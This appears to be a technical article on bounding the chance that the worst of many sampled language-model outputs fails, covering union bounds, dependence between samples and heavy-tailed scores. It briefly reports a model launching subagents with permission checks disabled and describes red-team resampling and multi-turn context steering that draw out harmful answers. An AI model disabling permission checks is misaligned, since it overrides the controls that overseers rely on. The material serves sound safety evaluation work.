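# Bounding the worst of many sampled outputs of a generative model

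## The question and the terms it needs

A generative model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, samples its responses at random, so the same prompt can produce a different response each time. Safety tests usually bound the probability that a single response is bad. People who run, attack or regulate the model tend to care about the worst response among very many, which that bound alone does not determine.

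If a model fails on one output in a million and people sample it a million times a day, it will produce one failure a day on average. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use the same numbers in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* and get the average right, but they put the probability of at least one harmful output a day at approximately 1, which is too high. If the outputs are independent, about 37% of days have no failures, and days with more than one bring the average up to one. If the outputs are related, failures can cluster on a few days, leaving far more than 37% of days with none even though the average is still one. These figures cover only whether the day's worst output crossed the threshold for failure, not how far past it the output went.

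### Outputs, scores and failures

An output is one response drawn at random from the model for a given prompt and fixed sampling settings. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes how this sampling works. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. The probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn. A fixed prompt and fixed settings therefore determine the possible outputs, the probability of each, and the total probability of the outputs that fail. Nobody can add up that total directly, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 different responses of 100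 tokens.

The definition includes the settings because they change the probabilities. Temperature, the most familiar setting, controls how random the choice of next token is. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model on one prompt at two temperatures and saw no harmful outputs at 0.7 and four at 1.0. A failure rate is therefore incomplete without the temperature at which it was measured.

A score is a number that a judge or a reward model gives an output to rate, for instance, its harmfulness or quality. Both are usually language models trained to grade text. A failure is an output whose score S is above a stated threshold t. Angell and colleagues use the judge from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests. It gives a score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and they count 0.75 or more as harmful, which on this scale is the same as above 0.5. Nazeri and colleagues use a label, which is a score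 with only two values, 0 for harmless and 1 for harmful. The label may come from a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. In every case the failure rate is the rate at which the judge flags outputs, so if the judge overlooks some kind of harm, the rate will omit it however many outputs are sampled.

The single-output failure probability, p, is the probability that one output, drawn in the stated way, is a failure. A tail bound is an upper limit on the probability that a score exceeds t, given as a function of t. For example, it might limit the probability of a score above 0.5 to one in a thousand and of a score above 0.9 to one in a million. A claim about how bad outputs can get needs a tail bound, which covers every threshold, because p covers only one.

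### The worst of n

Let n outputs have scores S₁, …, Sₙ. The worst of n is the maximum, M = max(S₁, …, Sₙ).

For any threshold t, "M exceeds t" and "at least one output scores above t" are the same event. If M exceeds t, then the output that attains the maximum scores above t. Conversely, if some output scores above t, the maximum is at least as large as that score, so it also exceeds t. For example, five outputs with scores 0, 0.25, 0, 0.75 and 0 have a maximum of 0.75, which is above 0.5 only because the fourth output scores above 0.5.

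The maximum of n scores passes a threshold exactly when at least one of the scores does, regardless of how the outputs arose or whether they influenced each other. This is useful because a maximum is awkward to handle directly, and we can replace it with the event "output 1 fails, or output 2 fails, or …", where an output fails if its score passes the threshold. By the union bound, the probability of this event is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities. However, the maximum doesn't measure how often outputs fail. A day with one failure and a day with fifty both count as a day on which the maximum passed the threshold.

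### Two layers of randomness

Chance determines both which prompt a deployed model receives and which output it draws for that prompt. Angell and colleagues observe that existing evaluations mostly vary the prompts, through diverse test sets or a search for adversarial inputs, and sample only one or a few outputs from each. Such a test can miss a prompt on which the model fails one time in a thousand.

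The per-prompt failure probability, θ, is the probability of failure on one fixed prompt. Averaging θ over prompts, weighted by how often each arrives, gives p = E[θ(X)], where X is a random incoming prompt. Because p depends on the stream of prompts as well as the model, a new group of users can change it even if the model stays the same.

Very different models can share a p of one in a million:

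- Every prompt has θ = 0.000001.
- One prompt in 100,000 has θ = 0.1, and all the others have θ = 0.

Submitting randomly drawn prompts once each cannot distinguish these two models, but repeatedly submitting one of the bad prompts will usually distinguish them within a few dozen tries.

Real models look more like the uneven case, at least in that θ varies widely between prompts. Angell and colleagues found some requests that produced a harmful output only after 10,000 or more samples, and others that produced one in a single attempt. They also found that rewording a request without adversarial intent could change its θ by several orders of magnitude. A θ measured on one wording may therefore be a poor estimate of the θ for even a close paraphrase.

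The literature has no settled name for θ. Angell and colleagues call it the query-risk. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call it the elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Nazeri and colleagues write it as p, which readers may confuse with the average over prompts, but their whole framework concerns one fixed prompt.

The "worst-query risk" defined by Jones and colleagues is also easy to confuse with the worst of n. It is the largest θ among n prompts, which is a maximum of probabilities, whereas the worst of n is a maximum of scores. If the largest θ among a thousand prompts is 0.01, the single output drawn for that prompt will most likely be harmless. The probability that the worst of n passes its threshold corresponds instead to their "aggregate risk", the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each of n prompts once.

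### Four words for how draws relate

Probability theory has standard terms for the ways in which one output can bear on another.

The *marginal* probability of an event is its probability when nothing else about what happened is taken into account. For the 17th output in a log of a million, the marginal probability of failure is the chance that it is a failure, judged without seeing its prompt or the other outputs. When each output is a response to a prompt from the same stream, that probability is p.

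A *conditional* probability takes some information as given. The chance that the 17th output is a failure, given the prompt that produced it, is that prompt's θ.

Outputs are *independent* if knowing any of them leaves the probabilities for the others unchanged. Two strangers who each send a randomly chosen prompt in a separate session get nearly independent outputs.

Outputs are *exchangeable* if reordering them does not change their joint distribution. For example, a hundred outputs sampled from one randomly chosen prompt, each in a fresh session, are exchangeable because swapping the 3rd and the 80th gives an equally likely sequence.

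Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but the converse is false, as the hundred samples illustrate. In the uneven model above, one prompt in 100,000 has θ = 0.1, so before any output is seen, each of the hundred has a failure probability of one in a million. If the first output fails, the prompt must have θ = 0.1, and the probability that the second also fails rises to 0.1. The outputs are independent given the prompt, each failing with probability θ, so the dependence comes entirely from not knowing which prompt it is.

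### Where the worst of many outputs matters

The clearest case is a large deployment. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 at about 2.5 billion messages a day. If each message brings one reply, a failure rate of one in a million means 2,500 failures a day on average. Jones and colleagues point out that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries. A test of that size can find no failures in a model that will fail every day in use, even if the test prompts are perfectly representative.

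A red team, meaning people or programs that deliberately try to make a model fail, can produce many outputs even without a large number of users. It may submit the same request many times. Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 outputs from Llama-3.1-8B for each of 313 harmful requests, with no trick in the wording, and the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. A red team may also use each refusal to design its next attempt. Such attempts are adaptive, and their scores are not draws from one fixed distribution.

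Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. The score measures quality, so a high maximum is the goal, whereas for a deployment or a red team it is the danger. The mathematics of the maximum is the same in both cases, so "worst of n" still means the highest score, even when a high score is desirable.

### Questions for a checker

Someone checking the claim that the chance of any failure in a million outputs is below 1% has to establish four things. The order matters, because n has no meaning until they know what is being counted, and they can't judge the source of a bound until they know what the bound is supposed to cover.

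1. What is one draw? It may be a single response, a whole conversation, or a task in which a model takes many steps. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports that its model Mythos 5.1 launched subagents (helper copies of itself) with permission checks disabled in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The unit there is one completion. A task that takes two hundred completions offers two hundred occasions for the behaviour, so getting from a rate per completion to a rate per task is already a worst-of-n problem. Conversations raise the same difficulty. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes Anthropic's argument that single-prompt tests may not reveal how models behave in real situations, where a model can respond well at first and give harmful information after a user has gradually changed the context. The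 answer to this question should also fix the sampling settings, the judge and the threshold.

2. What is n? A million sounds like a lot, but at 29,000 messages a second it covers about 35 seconds of traffic. The claim has to name a period or a number of attempts, and it has to count outputs. A thousand prompts with a thousand samples each make a million outputs, and so do a million prompts with one sample each. For an attacker who stops at the first success, n should be the largest number of attempts that the attacker could make.

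3. How are the draws related? They may come from unrelated users, from one prompt resubmitted many times, from successive turns of one conversation, or from an attacker who learns along the way. The same p can describe a single output in any of these. Jones and colleagues state their own choice openly: their misuse forecasts concern non-adaptive adversaries, whose queries all come from one distribution. A reader who applies those forecasts to an adaptive attacker has changed the answer to this question without noticing.

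4. Where did the single-output bound come from? It may rest on a mathematical proof, on a count of failures in a test, on monitoring of past use, or on an extrapolation. Anthropic's 0.01% comes from monitoring, so it counts what the monitors caught in the traffic they watched; it is an observed frequency, and turning it into an upper limit for future outputs takes a further argument. A bound from a test carries over to deployment only if the test prompts resemble the ones that users will send, which Jones and colleagues assume outright. Deliberate attacks give evidence of yet another kind. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, uses AI agents to hunt for misbehaviour in its models, and according to a news report, RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, it acknowledges that the results depend on the access and resources of those agents and do not show how often the problems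 occur in real use. Such an audit can prove that a failure is possible, but it does not supply p. Finally, the checker should find out whether the bound limits p or θ. A bound on θ for one prompt, however rigorous, leaves every other prompt open, and a bound on the average p allows some prompts to fail nearly every time.

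## From one output to the worst of n

The union bound, also known as Boole's inequality, extends a bound on one output to a bound on many. If each of n outputs fails with probability at most p, the probability that at least one fails is at most np. Likewise, if each output's score exceeds t with probability at most p(t), for every threshold t, then the worst (highest) of the n scores exceeds t with probability at most np(t). How fast the worst score can grow with n therefore depends on how fast p(t) falls as t increases.

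### The union bound

Let N be the number of failures among n outputs. Write I for a variable that equals 1 if there is any failure and 0 if there is none. I never exceeds N, because N is at least 1 whenever I is 1. The average of I therefore cannot exceed the average of N, and the average of I is the probability of any failure:

P(any failure) = E[I] ≤ E[N] = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ ≤ np,

where pᵢ is the failure probability of the i-th output. The middle equality holds because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, whether or not the terms have anything to do with each other. No step uses independence. A probability also cannot exceed 1, so the full statement is P(any failure) ≤ min(1, np).

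The proof assumes that p bounds the marginal failure probability of each of the n outputs. If the outputs answer different streams of prompts, we can add their separate failure probabilities. Suppose 900,000 outputs go to ordinary users at a failure probability of 10^-8 each, and 100,000 go to automated agents at 10^-7 each. The chance of at least one failure is then at most 0.009 + 0.010, or 1.9%.

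The bound E[N] exceeds the true probability by the expected number of failures after the first, because N counts every failure and I counts only the first. The gap is zero if two failures never occur together. This happens, for example, if output i fails when a single uniform random number between 0 and 1 lands in the i-th of n non-overlapping intervals of length p. Each output then fails with probability p, and the chance of at least one failure is exactly np (for np up to 1). Ramachandra and Natarajan (2020), in *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence*, state the general result that the largest possible probability of at least one event, over all the ways the events could be related, is min(1, Σpᵢ). No smaller bound can therefore be proved from the single-output probabilities alone. The true probability can still be much smaller than the bound, and it is just p if the outputs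 all fail together or not at all.

### The exact value for independent outputs

If the n outputs are independent and each fails with probability p, all n are harmless with probability (1−p)^n, so at least one fails with probability 1−(1−p)^n. The two calculations compare as follows when p is one in a million.

| Outputs, n | Expected failures, np | Union bound | Exact value if independent | Ratio |
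|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.995% | 1.005 |
| 10^5 | 0.1 | 10% | 9.52% | 1.05 |
| 10^6 | 1 | 100% | 63.2% | 1.58 |
| 10^7 | 10 | 100% | 99.995% | 1.00 |

The ratio peaks near np = 1 and never exceeds e/(e−1), about 1.58. To prove this, let x = np. Since 1−p ≤ e^(−p), the exact value is at least 1−e^(−x).

- If x ≥ 1, then 1−e^(−x) is at least 1−1/e, about 0.632, and min(1, x) is 1.
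- If x is between 0 and 1, the curve 1−e^(−x) is concave, so it lies on or above the straight line that joins its values at 0 and 1. That line has height 0.632x, and min(1, x) is x.

In both cases min(1, np) is at most 1/0.632 ≈ 1.58 times the exact value. The same proof works for unequal probabilities with x = Σpᵢ. Setting p = 1/n gives a ratio of 1.33 for two outputs, 1.54 for ten and 1.58 for a million, so the constant cannot be lowered.

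The union bound is nearly exact for independent outputs at the low total risks that safety claims usually involve, although people often call it crude. At a total risk of 1%, it overstates the risk by half a percent of that 1%. Assuming independence makes a noticeable difference only when np is close to 1 or above. At np = 1, it lowers the figure from 100% to 63%, which is rarely enough to save a claim. Independence also has to be justified. In the interval arrangement above, with np = 1, a failure is certain, so 63% would be wrong.

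The factor of 1.58 applies to more than the chance of at least one failure. *Dimension Dependent Correlation Gap Bounds under Restricted Independence* (Ramachandra, 2026) discusses the correlation gap, which is the ratio between the largest expected value of a quantity under arbitrary dependence and its expected value under independence. An earlier theorem shows that this ratio is at most e/(e−1), about 1.58, for every non-negative quantity that is monotone and submodular. This means that an extra failure never lowers the quantity, and never raises it by more when other failures are already present. The simplest example is whether there is at least one failure, and another is the number of different kinds of harm in a log, if each output has one kind of harm that it would add by failing. A tester who computes the expected number of kinds as though the outputs were independent therefore underestimates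 it by at most a factor of 1.58.

Checking that no two outputs are correlated does not justify using the independent formula, because larger groups of outputs may still be related. Ramachandra and Natarajan worked out the largest possible probability of at least one failure when every pair of events is independent. If each of n outputs fails with probability p, it is the smaller of 1 and np − (n−1)p². For a million outputs with a one-in-a-million chance of failure each, that is 99.9999%, against 63.2% under full independence. Pairwise independence therefore barely lowers the bound for a large deployment in which each output has a tiny probability of failure. It lowers the bound more when one event is much more likely than the rest. If one event has probability 1/2 and the others add up to 1/2, the bound falls from 100% to 75%, and Ramachandra and Natarajan prove that it can never fall by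 a larger proportion.

### Dividing a total risk among n outputs

If each output fails with probability at most δ/n, then by the union bound the chance of any failure in n outputs is at most δ. Statisticians call this the Bonferroni correction. To show this way that the chance of any failure in a million outputs is at most 1%, we need a single-output bound of 0.01/1,000,000 = 10^-8.

Someone who can show that the outputs are independent may allow each one slightly more than δ/n, namely 1−(1−δ)^(1/n). For δ = 1% and n = 10^6, that is 1.005 × 10^-8. An appendix to *Algorithmic Aspects of Todas Theorem* (2025) shows that n times this allowance exceeds δ by less than −log(1−δ) − δ, which is at most δ² for δ below one half (log is the natural logarithm throughout). At δ = 10%, the excess is at most 0.54 percentage points. For small δ, the simple rule is therefore only slightly stricter than necessary,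 even when the outputs are independent.

The shares can be unequal as long as they sum to δ. If δ is 1%, an operator with a million outputs could give half of it to a thousand risky agent tasks, or 5 × 10^-6 each, and the other half to the remaining 999,000 outputs, or about 5 × 10^-9 each.

ChatGPT produced about 2.5 billion outputs a day in mid-2025. To keep the chance of any failure in a day's outputs to 1%, the rule requires p ≤ 4 × 10^-12. For a year at that rate, it requires p to be at most about 10^-14. An operator who cannot show that p is this small can still make an honest claim about the expected number of failures, which is np even if the outputs are dependent. A checker should not accept that claim as a substitute for one about the chance of any failure.

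### Levels for the worst score

Replace "output i fails" by "output i scores above t". Because the maximum M exceeds t exactly when some score does,

P(M > t) ≤ n·P(S > t)

for every t. Given a tolerated risk δ, solve n·P(S > t) = δ for t. With probability at least 1−δ, the worst of n stays at or below that level.

The answer depends heavily on how quickly the tail falls. The table uses δ = 0.01 and four tail bounds at unit scale, meaning the score enters each formula without a multiplier. Multiplying the scores by c multiplies every level by c.

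| Tail bound on P(S > t) | Class | Level t | n = 1 | n = 10^6 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| exp(−t²/2) | sub-Gaussian | √(2 log(n/δ)) | 3.0 | 6.1 | ×2 |
| exp(−t) | sub-exponential | log(n/δ) | 4.6 | 18.4 | ×4 |
| exp(−√t) | sub-Weibull, a = 1/2 | (log(n/δ))² | 21 | 339 | ×16 |
| t^(−2), for t ≥ 1 | power law | √(n/δ) | 10 | 10,000 | ×1,000 |

The first three rows all depend on n through log(n/δ). With δ = 0.01, going from one output to a million quadruples this logarithm, from log(100) to log(100,000,000). The sub-Gaussian level depends on its square root and doubles, while the level in the third row depends on its square and grows sixteenfold. The power-law level grows in proportion to √n, so it becomes 1,000 times as large.

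Another tenfold increase, to ten million outputs, raises the levels to 6.4, 20.7, 429 and 31,600. The worst case an operator should expect barely rises if the scores are sub-Gaussian, but triples if they follow a power law.

The power law's level at n = 1 is lower than the one above it. This is because t^(−2) lies below exp(−√t) for all t between about 2 and 74. The power law becomes the heavier tail only beyond 74, where both probabilities are about one in 5,500. A test on a few thousand outputs can therefore make the score with the far worse maximum at large n look safer.

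### The expected maximum

The levels above hold with 99% probability. The average of M is smaller, and for sub-Gaussian scores there is a short proof of how fast it grows. It starts from the moment generating function, E[exp(sS)], regarded as a function of s. A score is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if

E[exp(sS)] ≤ exp(σ²s²/2) for every real s.

This condition implies that the mean is zero, so S here is the score minus its mean. A normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ satisfies the condition with equality. Now suppose we have n such scores, with any dependence among them, and let s be positive.

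1. exp(sM) is the largest of the terms exp(sSᵢ), so it is at most their sum. Taking expectations gives E[exp(sM)] ≤ n·exp(σ²s²/2).
2. The exponential function is convex. Jensen's inequality, by which a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function, gives exp(s·E[M]) ≤ E[exp(sM)].
3. Combine the two, take logarithms and divide by s. The result is E[M] ≤ (log n)/s + σ²s/2.
4. The right-hand side is smallest at s = √(2 log n)/σ, where its two terms are equal. Hence E[M] ≤ σ√(2 log n).

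Step 1 is a form of the union bound because it replaces a maximum with a sum. *Concentration Inequalities for Statistical Inference* (2020) contains this proof and the matching tail bound P(M > t) ≤ n·exp(−t²/(2σ²)), which gives the first row of the table.

For a million outputs, the bound is 5.26σ, and the true average of the worst score is about 4.86σ when scores are independent and normal. For a hundred outputs, the figures are 3.03σ and 2.51σ. The bound is a little high in both cases, but its relative error shrinks as n grows.

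The sub-Gaussian bound is useless for many safety scores, however. Any score between 0 and 1 is sub-Gaussian with σ = 1/2, by Hoeffding's lemma. With n = 8, the bound on the average maximum is then 1.02 above the mean, which is higher than any possible score. Growth rates therefore don't matter for a judge like the StrongREJECT one, whose scores stop at 1. The important quantity is the probability p that a single output gets a top score, which the bound np already uses. Growth rates matter for scores with no upper limit, such as the raw output of many reward models.

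Sometimes the only thing known about a score is that one of its moments is finite, say E[|S|^q] ≤ C^q for some q ≥ 1. Replacing the maximum by a sum still works. The q-th power of the largest |Sᵢ| is at most the sum of all the q-th powers, so its expectation is at most nC^q, and Jensen's inequality gives

E[max |Sᵢ|] ≤ C·n^(1/q).

For a million outputs, the factor n^(1/q) is 1,000 when q = 2, about 32 when q = 4 and about 4 when q = 10. Higher moments give slower growth, although C usually rises with q. For a standard normal score, the tenth moment gives a bound of 7.9, compared with 5.26 from the moment generating function. If every moment is finite, the growth is slower than any fixed positive power of n.

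Evaluation reports often give only a mean and a standard deviation. By Chebyshev's inequality, a standard deviation of 1 guarantees only that the probability of a score more than t above the mean is at most t^(−2), which is the case q = 2. A checker who knows only the standard deviation must therefore use the last row of the table, where the level for the worst of a million is 10,000 standard deviations. To use the 6.1 in the first row, the checker needs evidence about the tail.

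### Tails heavier than exponential

Some scores have tails that fall like exp(−t^a) with a below 1, which is slower than an exponential but faster than a power law. Their moments are all finite, so a power of n overstates how fast the worst score grows. But the proof for sub-Gaussian scores fails at its first step, which requires exp(sS) to have a finite expectation. If P(S > t) = exp(−√t), exp(sS) grows faster than the tail shrinks, so its expectation is infinite for every positive s.

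The usual fix is to replace exp(sx) with a function that suits the tail. Let ψ(x) = exp(x^a) − 1, and define the sub-Weibull norm of the score as the smallest K for which E[ψ(|S|/K)] ≤ 1. K measures scale, as σ did before. Let M now denote the largest |Sᵢ| among n scores. If each score has norm at most K, bounding the maximum by the sum gives E[ψ(M/K)] ≤ n. When ψ is convex, Jensen's inequality gives ψ(E[M]/K) ≤ n, and inverting ψ gives E[M] ≤ K(log(1+n))^(1/a).

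But ψ is convex everywhere only for a ≥ 1. For a below 1 it is concave up to the point x* = ((1−a)/a)^(1/a), which is 1 when a = 1/2, and convex beyond it, so Jensen's inequality does not apply. *Concentration Inequalities for Statistical Inference* states the result for every positive a, and as stated it is false. A counterexample with a = 1/2 is a score that equals 2.56 with probability 0.253 and 0 otherwise. Its norm is 1 and its mean is 0.648, but for n = 1 the formula bounds the mean by (log 2)² = 0.48.

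Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, repair the proof by cutting off the part of ψ that causes the trouble. (They write the tail exponent as θ, which here already means the per-prompt failure probability.) Their function g(x) is zero up to x* and equals ψ(x) − ψ(x*) from there on. It is convex, it never decreases, and it never exceeds ψ. Jensen's inequality therefore applies to g and gives g(E[M]/K) ≤ E[g(M/K)] ≤ n, from which ψ(E[M]/K) ≤ n + ψ(x*). Inverting ψ yields

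E[M] ≤ K·(log(n + exp((1−a)/a)))^(1/a), for 0 < a < 1.

The scores may again depend on each other in any way. The repair adds the term exp((1−a)/a) inside the logarithm. At a = 1/2 this term is 2.7, and the bound for a million outputs rounds to 191K with or without it. The term matters when n or a is very small. At a = 0.05 it is about 180 million.

Two other ways of bounding the maximum can easily lead to very large constants. One is to bound the norm of the maximum and then convert that into a bound on the expectation. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, once n is moderately large, a standard version of this method gives a bound at least 9.87·Γ(1/a + 1) times theirs, where Γ is the gamma function. This factor is about 20 at a = 1/2 and about 240 at a = 1/4.

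A tail bound for single outputs should go straight into the union bound n·P(S > t), because going through the norm of the maximum can give a much higher level than necessary. Chang (2026), in *Worst-Case Maximal Inequalities for Heavy-tailed Random Vectors*, proves that this norm is at most K(log₂(2n))^(1/a) for every a > 0. Chang raises the sum of the terms exp((|Sᵢ|/K)^a), whose expectation is at most 2n, to the power 1/log₂(2n). The result has expectation at most (2n)^(1/log₂(2n)) = 2, as the definition of the norm requires. The argument doesn't need ψ to be convex, so it covers a < 1 without modification. Chang calls the resulting comparison crude for the averages that the paper studies, and it is also crude for the tail of a maximum. For a = 1/2, a million outputs and δ = 1%, the norm of the maximum gives a level of about 12,300K, whereas applying the union bound to the single-output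 tail 2·exp(−√(t/K)) gives 365K. The gap arises because the union bound adds log n to log(2/δ), while going through the norm multiplies log(2/δ) by log₂(2n).

### Why the growth rates cannot be improved

Each of these growth rates occurs in some set of independent draws, so none of them can be lowered for the whole class. If a single score S has P(S > t) = 1/n, then at least one of n independent scores exceeds t with probability 1−(1−1/n)^n, which is more than 63%. For non-negative scores, the expected maximum is therefore at least 0.63t.

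If the tail is exactly exp(−t^a), the level is (log n)^(1/a). Zhang and colleagues use this calculation to show that their rate is the right one. The level is √(2 log n) for exp(−t²/2) and √n for t^(−2). Limit laws for maxima describe the full distribution of M when n is large, but this calculation is enough to find the rates.

A bound that covers every distribution with a given finite q-th moment must grow at least in proportion to n^(1/q). For each n, one distribution gives a score of n^(1/q) with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise. Its q-th moment is 1, and n independent draws have an expected maximum above 0.63·n^(1/q). *Concentration Inequalities for Statistical Inference* proves that the expected maximum grows more slowly than n^(1/q) for any single fixed distribution with a finite q-th moment, but this doesn't help someone who has one value of n and does not know the distribution.

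The 99% levels are even tighter. If the scores are independent and a tail bound in the table is exact, the probability that any of a million outputs passes the corresponding level is 0.995% instead of 1%. Correcting for this would lower the power-law level by a quarter of a percent and the other three by less.

Dependence cannot make the expected maximum much worse either. For non-negative scores, E[M] is the integral of P(M > t) over t from 0 upwards. Whatever the dependence, P(M > t) is at most min(1, n·P(S > t)), and at each t this bound is at most 1.58 times the value of P(M > t) for independent scores. Integrating over t shows that the expected worst of n is at most 1.58 times what it would be if the scores were independent with the same single-output distribution.

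For the tail exp(−√t) and a million outputs, the integral of min(1, n·P(S > t)) is 220, and the exact expected maximum for independent scores is 209. The bound of Zhang and colleagues gives 763, because the score's norm K is 4. Their inequality has the right growth rate and applies even when only the norm is known, but integrating an explicit tail can give a considerably tighter bound.

### Justifying the tail

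A test at a moderate threshold does not show which of these rates applies. For example, if 1% of outputs score above 3, each of the four shapes can be rescaled to match that result exactly.

| Shape of tail | P(score above 6) | Expected number above 6 in 1,000 outputs | 1% level for the worst of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| exp(−t²/2) | 10^-8 | 0.00001 | 6 |
| exp(−t) | 10^-4 | 0.1 | 12 |
| exp(−√t) | 0.0015 | 1.5 | 48 |
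| t^(−2) | 0.0025 | 2.5 | 3,000 |

A test of a thousand independent outputs would most likely contain about ten scores above 3 in all four cases. Scores above 6 would be evidence against the first shape, but their absence would prove little, because the third shape produces none in 22% of such tests and the fourth produces none in 8%. A thousand outputs also cannot reliably distinguish the third shape, with an expected 1.5 scores above 6, from the fourth, with an expected 2.5, although the levels in those two rows differ by a factor of more than sixty.

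More data at moderate scores may not help, because the extreme scores can come from a different source. Suppose one output in 100,000 answers an unusual kind of prompt, and the scores of such outputs have a much heavier tail than the rest. A test of a thousand outputs has a 99% chance of containing none of them. A million outputs will contain about ten, and those ten may set the maximum. Even a curve that fits the scores of all the other outputs perfectly gives no evidence about the scores of those ten.

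The choice of tail class therefore needs a justification other than a good fit in the middle of the distribution. The simplest is a ceiling on the score, which the maximum can never exceed, though we can't tell from the ceiling how bad the outputs that reach it are. For scores without a ceiling, a light tail is a poor default. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier evidence of heavy tails in reward-model scores, and their experiments suggest that attacks on a reward model's weaknesses can produce heavy tails even when nobody has altered the scores.

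The class also depends on the units of the score. If S has the tail t^(−2), then log S has the tail exp(−2t), which is sub-exponential, and the level of 10,000 for the worst of a million becomes log(10,000), or 9.2. The outputs and their ranking are unchanged, and the same outputs fail at the corresponding threshold. A claim that the worst score grows slowly with n is therefore informative only if we know what a given increase in the score means for harm or quality.

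## Dependent samples with the same single-output risk

The union bound has to cover the worst possible dependence between the outputs. When failures tend to occur together, the chance of at least one failure among n outputs can be far smaller than np. Knowing how the outputs depend on each other can therefore sometimes justify a much lower figure than the union bound, but a wrong guess about that dependence can produce a figure that is much too low.

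### The range from p to np

The chance of at least one failure is never below p, because the first output fails with probability p. It equals p when all n outputs are identical. This happens when an operator stores one answer and serves copies to everyone who asks the same question, or when the software always picks the most probable next token instead of drawing one at random. At the other extreme, the chance is np (for np up to 1) if no two outputs can fail together.

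For a million outputs, each with probability p = 10^-8 of being bad, the probability that at least one is bad can range from 10^-8 to 1%, depending on how the outputs are related. If they are independent, it is 0.995%. Dependence can raise the independent figure by at most a factor of 1.58, but it can lower it by a factor of up to n, the number of outputs.

A simple identity shows where in this range a system lies. Let m be the average number of failures in those batches of n outputs that contain at least one. The expected number of failures, np, is the chance of having any, multiplied by m, so

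P(any failure) = np/m.

Suppose each of n outputs fails with probability p, and let m be the average number of failures in batches that have at least one. The risk of at least one failure is then np/m. The value of m ranges from 1, when failures never coincide, to n, when all outputs are identical. If np = 0.01, independent outputs give an m of about 1.005 and a risk of about 1%, while failures that come fifty at a time give a risk of 0.02%. A test that draws one output per prompt, in separate sessions, can estimate p but gives no information about m.

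### Outputs that share a prompt

Failures often come in groups because the outputs answer the same prompt. Suppose someone draws a prompt at random and samples it n times, each time in a fresh session. Given the prompt, the outputs are independent, and all n are harmless with probability (1−θ)^n. Averaging over prompts gives

P(any failure) = 1 − E[(1−θ)^n].

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, use this formula for a welcome event, namely that at least one of n attempts at a problem is correct. They also prove that the result never exceeds the independent figure. As a function of θ, (1−θ)^n is convex, so by Jensen's inequality its average is at least its value at the average θ, which is p. Hence E[(1−θ)^n] ≥ (1−p)^n, and

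P(any failure) ≤ 1 − (1−p)^n.

For n ≥ 2, the two sides are equal only if θ is the same for every prompt. Spreading θ more widely around the same average can only lower the left-hand side, because more of the failures then occur in batches that already contain another failure.

Suppose 1% of prompts have θ = 0.1 and the rest have θ = 0, so p = 0.001. A thousand outputs contain one failure on average, however they are divided among prompts.

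| How the 1,000 outputs arise | Chance of any failure |
|---|---|
| 1,000 random prompts, one output each | 63.2% |
| 100 random prompts, 10 outputs each | 48.0% |
| 10 random prompts, 100 outputs each | 9.6% |
| 1 random prompt, 1,000 outputs | 1.0% |

In the last row, the prompt is harmless 99% of the time, and otherwise it produces about a hundred failures. A user who picks a prompt at random and regenerates the answer 999 times therefore has a 1% chance of seeing any failure. That figure is far too low for an attacker who already knows a weak prompt, because ten draws from that prompt have a 65% chance of producing at least one failure.

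The Jensen argument needs the outputs to be independent once the prompt is fixed. Bay and Yearick's data support this, though for correct answers rather than harmful ones. The correlation between two attempts at the same randomly chosen problem is Var(θ)/(p(1−p)), where θ is now the success rate on that problem. This correlation was between 0.41 and 0.61 in logs of 10,000 attempts per problem by two Llama-3 models on two mathematics benchmarks, all of it due to differences in difficulty between problems. Bay and Yearick tested for further dependence in five sessions in which a smaller Llama model made 256 attempts at each of 500 problems. The correlation left after allowing for difficulty was about 0.0007, as expected from software that uses fresh random numbers for each draw, but this test covers one model at one temperature. A checker should still ask about caches, fixed random seeds and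 memory carried between sessions.

### What pairs of outputs can establish

A correlation describes outputs two at a time. To see how far such information goes, let N be the number of failures again. The average of N² is the sum of P(outputs i and j both fail) over all i and j, including i = j, so it depends only on pairs. Frolov (2014), in *On lower and upper bounds for probabilities of unions*, credits Chung and Erdős (1952) with the simplest lower bound of this kind:

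P(any failure) ≥ (E[N])²/E[N²].

To prove it, let I be 1 if there is at least one failure and 0 otherwise, so that N = N·I. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives (E[N·I])² ≤ E[N²]·E[I²], and E[I²] is the probability of at least one failure.

Frolov also derives an upper bound from the same two averages:

P(any failure) ≤ (1 + 1/n)·E[N] − E[N²]/n.

The right-hand side is the average of N(n+1−N)/n. This expression is 0 when N = 0 and at least 1 when N is from 1 to n, so it is never below I.

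For the thousand outputs on one random prompt, E[N] = 1 and E[N²] = 100.9. The lower bound is 0.99%, close to the true 1.0%, but the upper bound is 90%. Suppose instead that one prompt in 10,000 always fails and every other prompt has θ = 0.0009. To within a percent, p is still 0.001 and the correlation between two draws on the same prompt is still 0.1, but a thousand draws on one random prompt produce a failure with probability 59%. An operator who has measured p and the correlation therefore can't conclude that the risk is only 1%.

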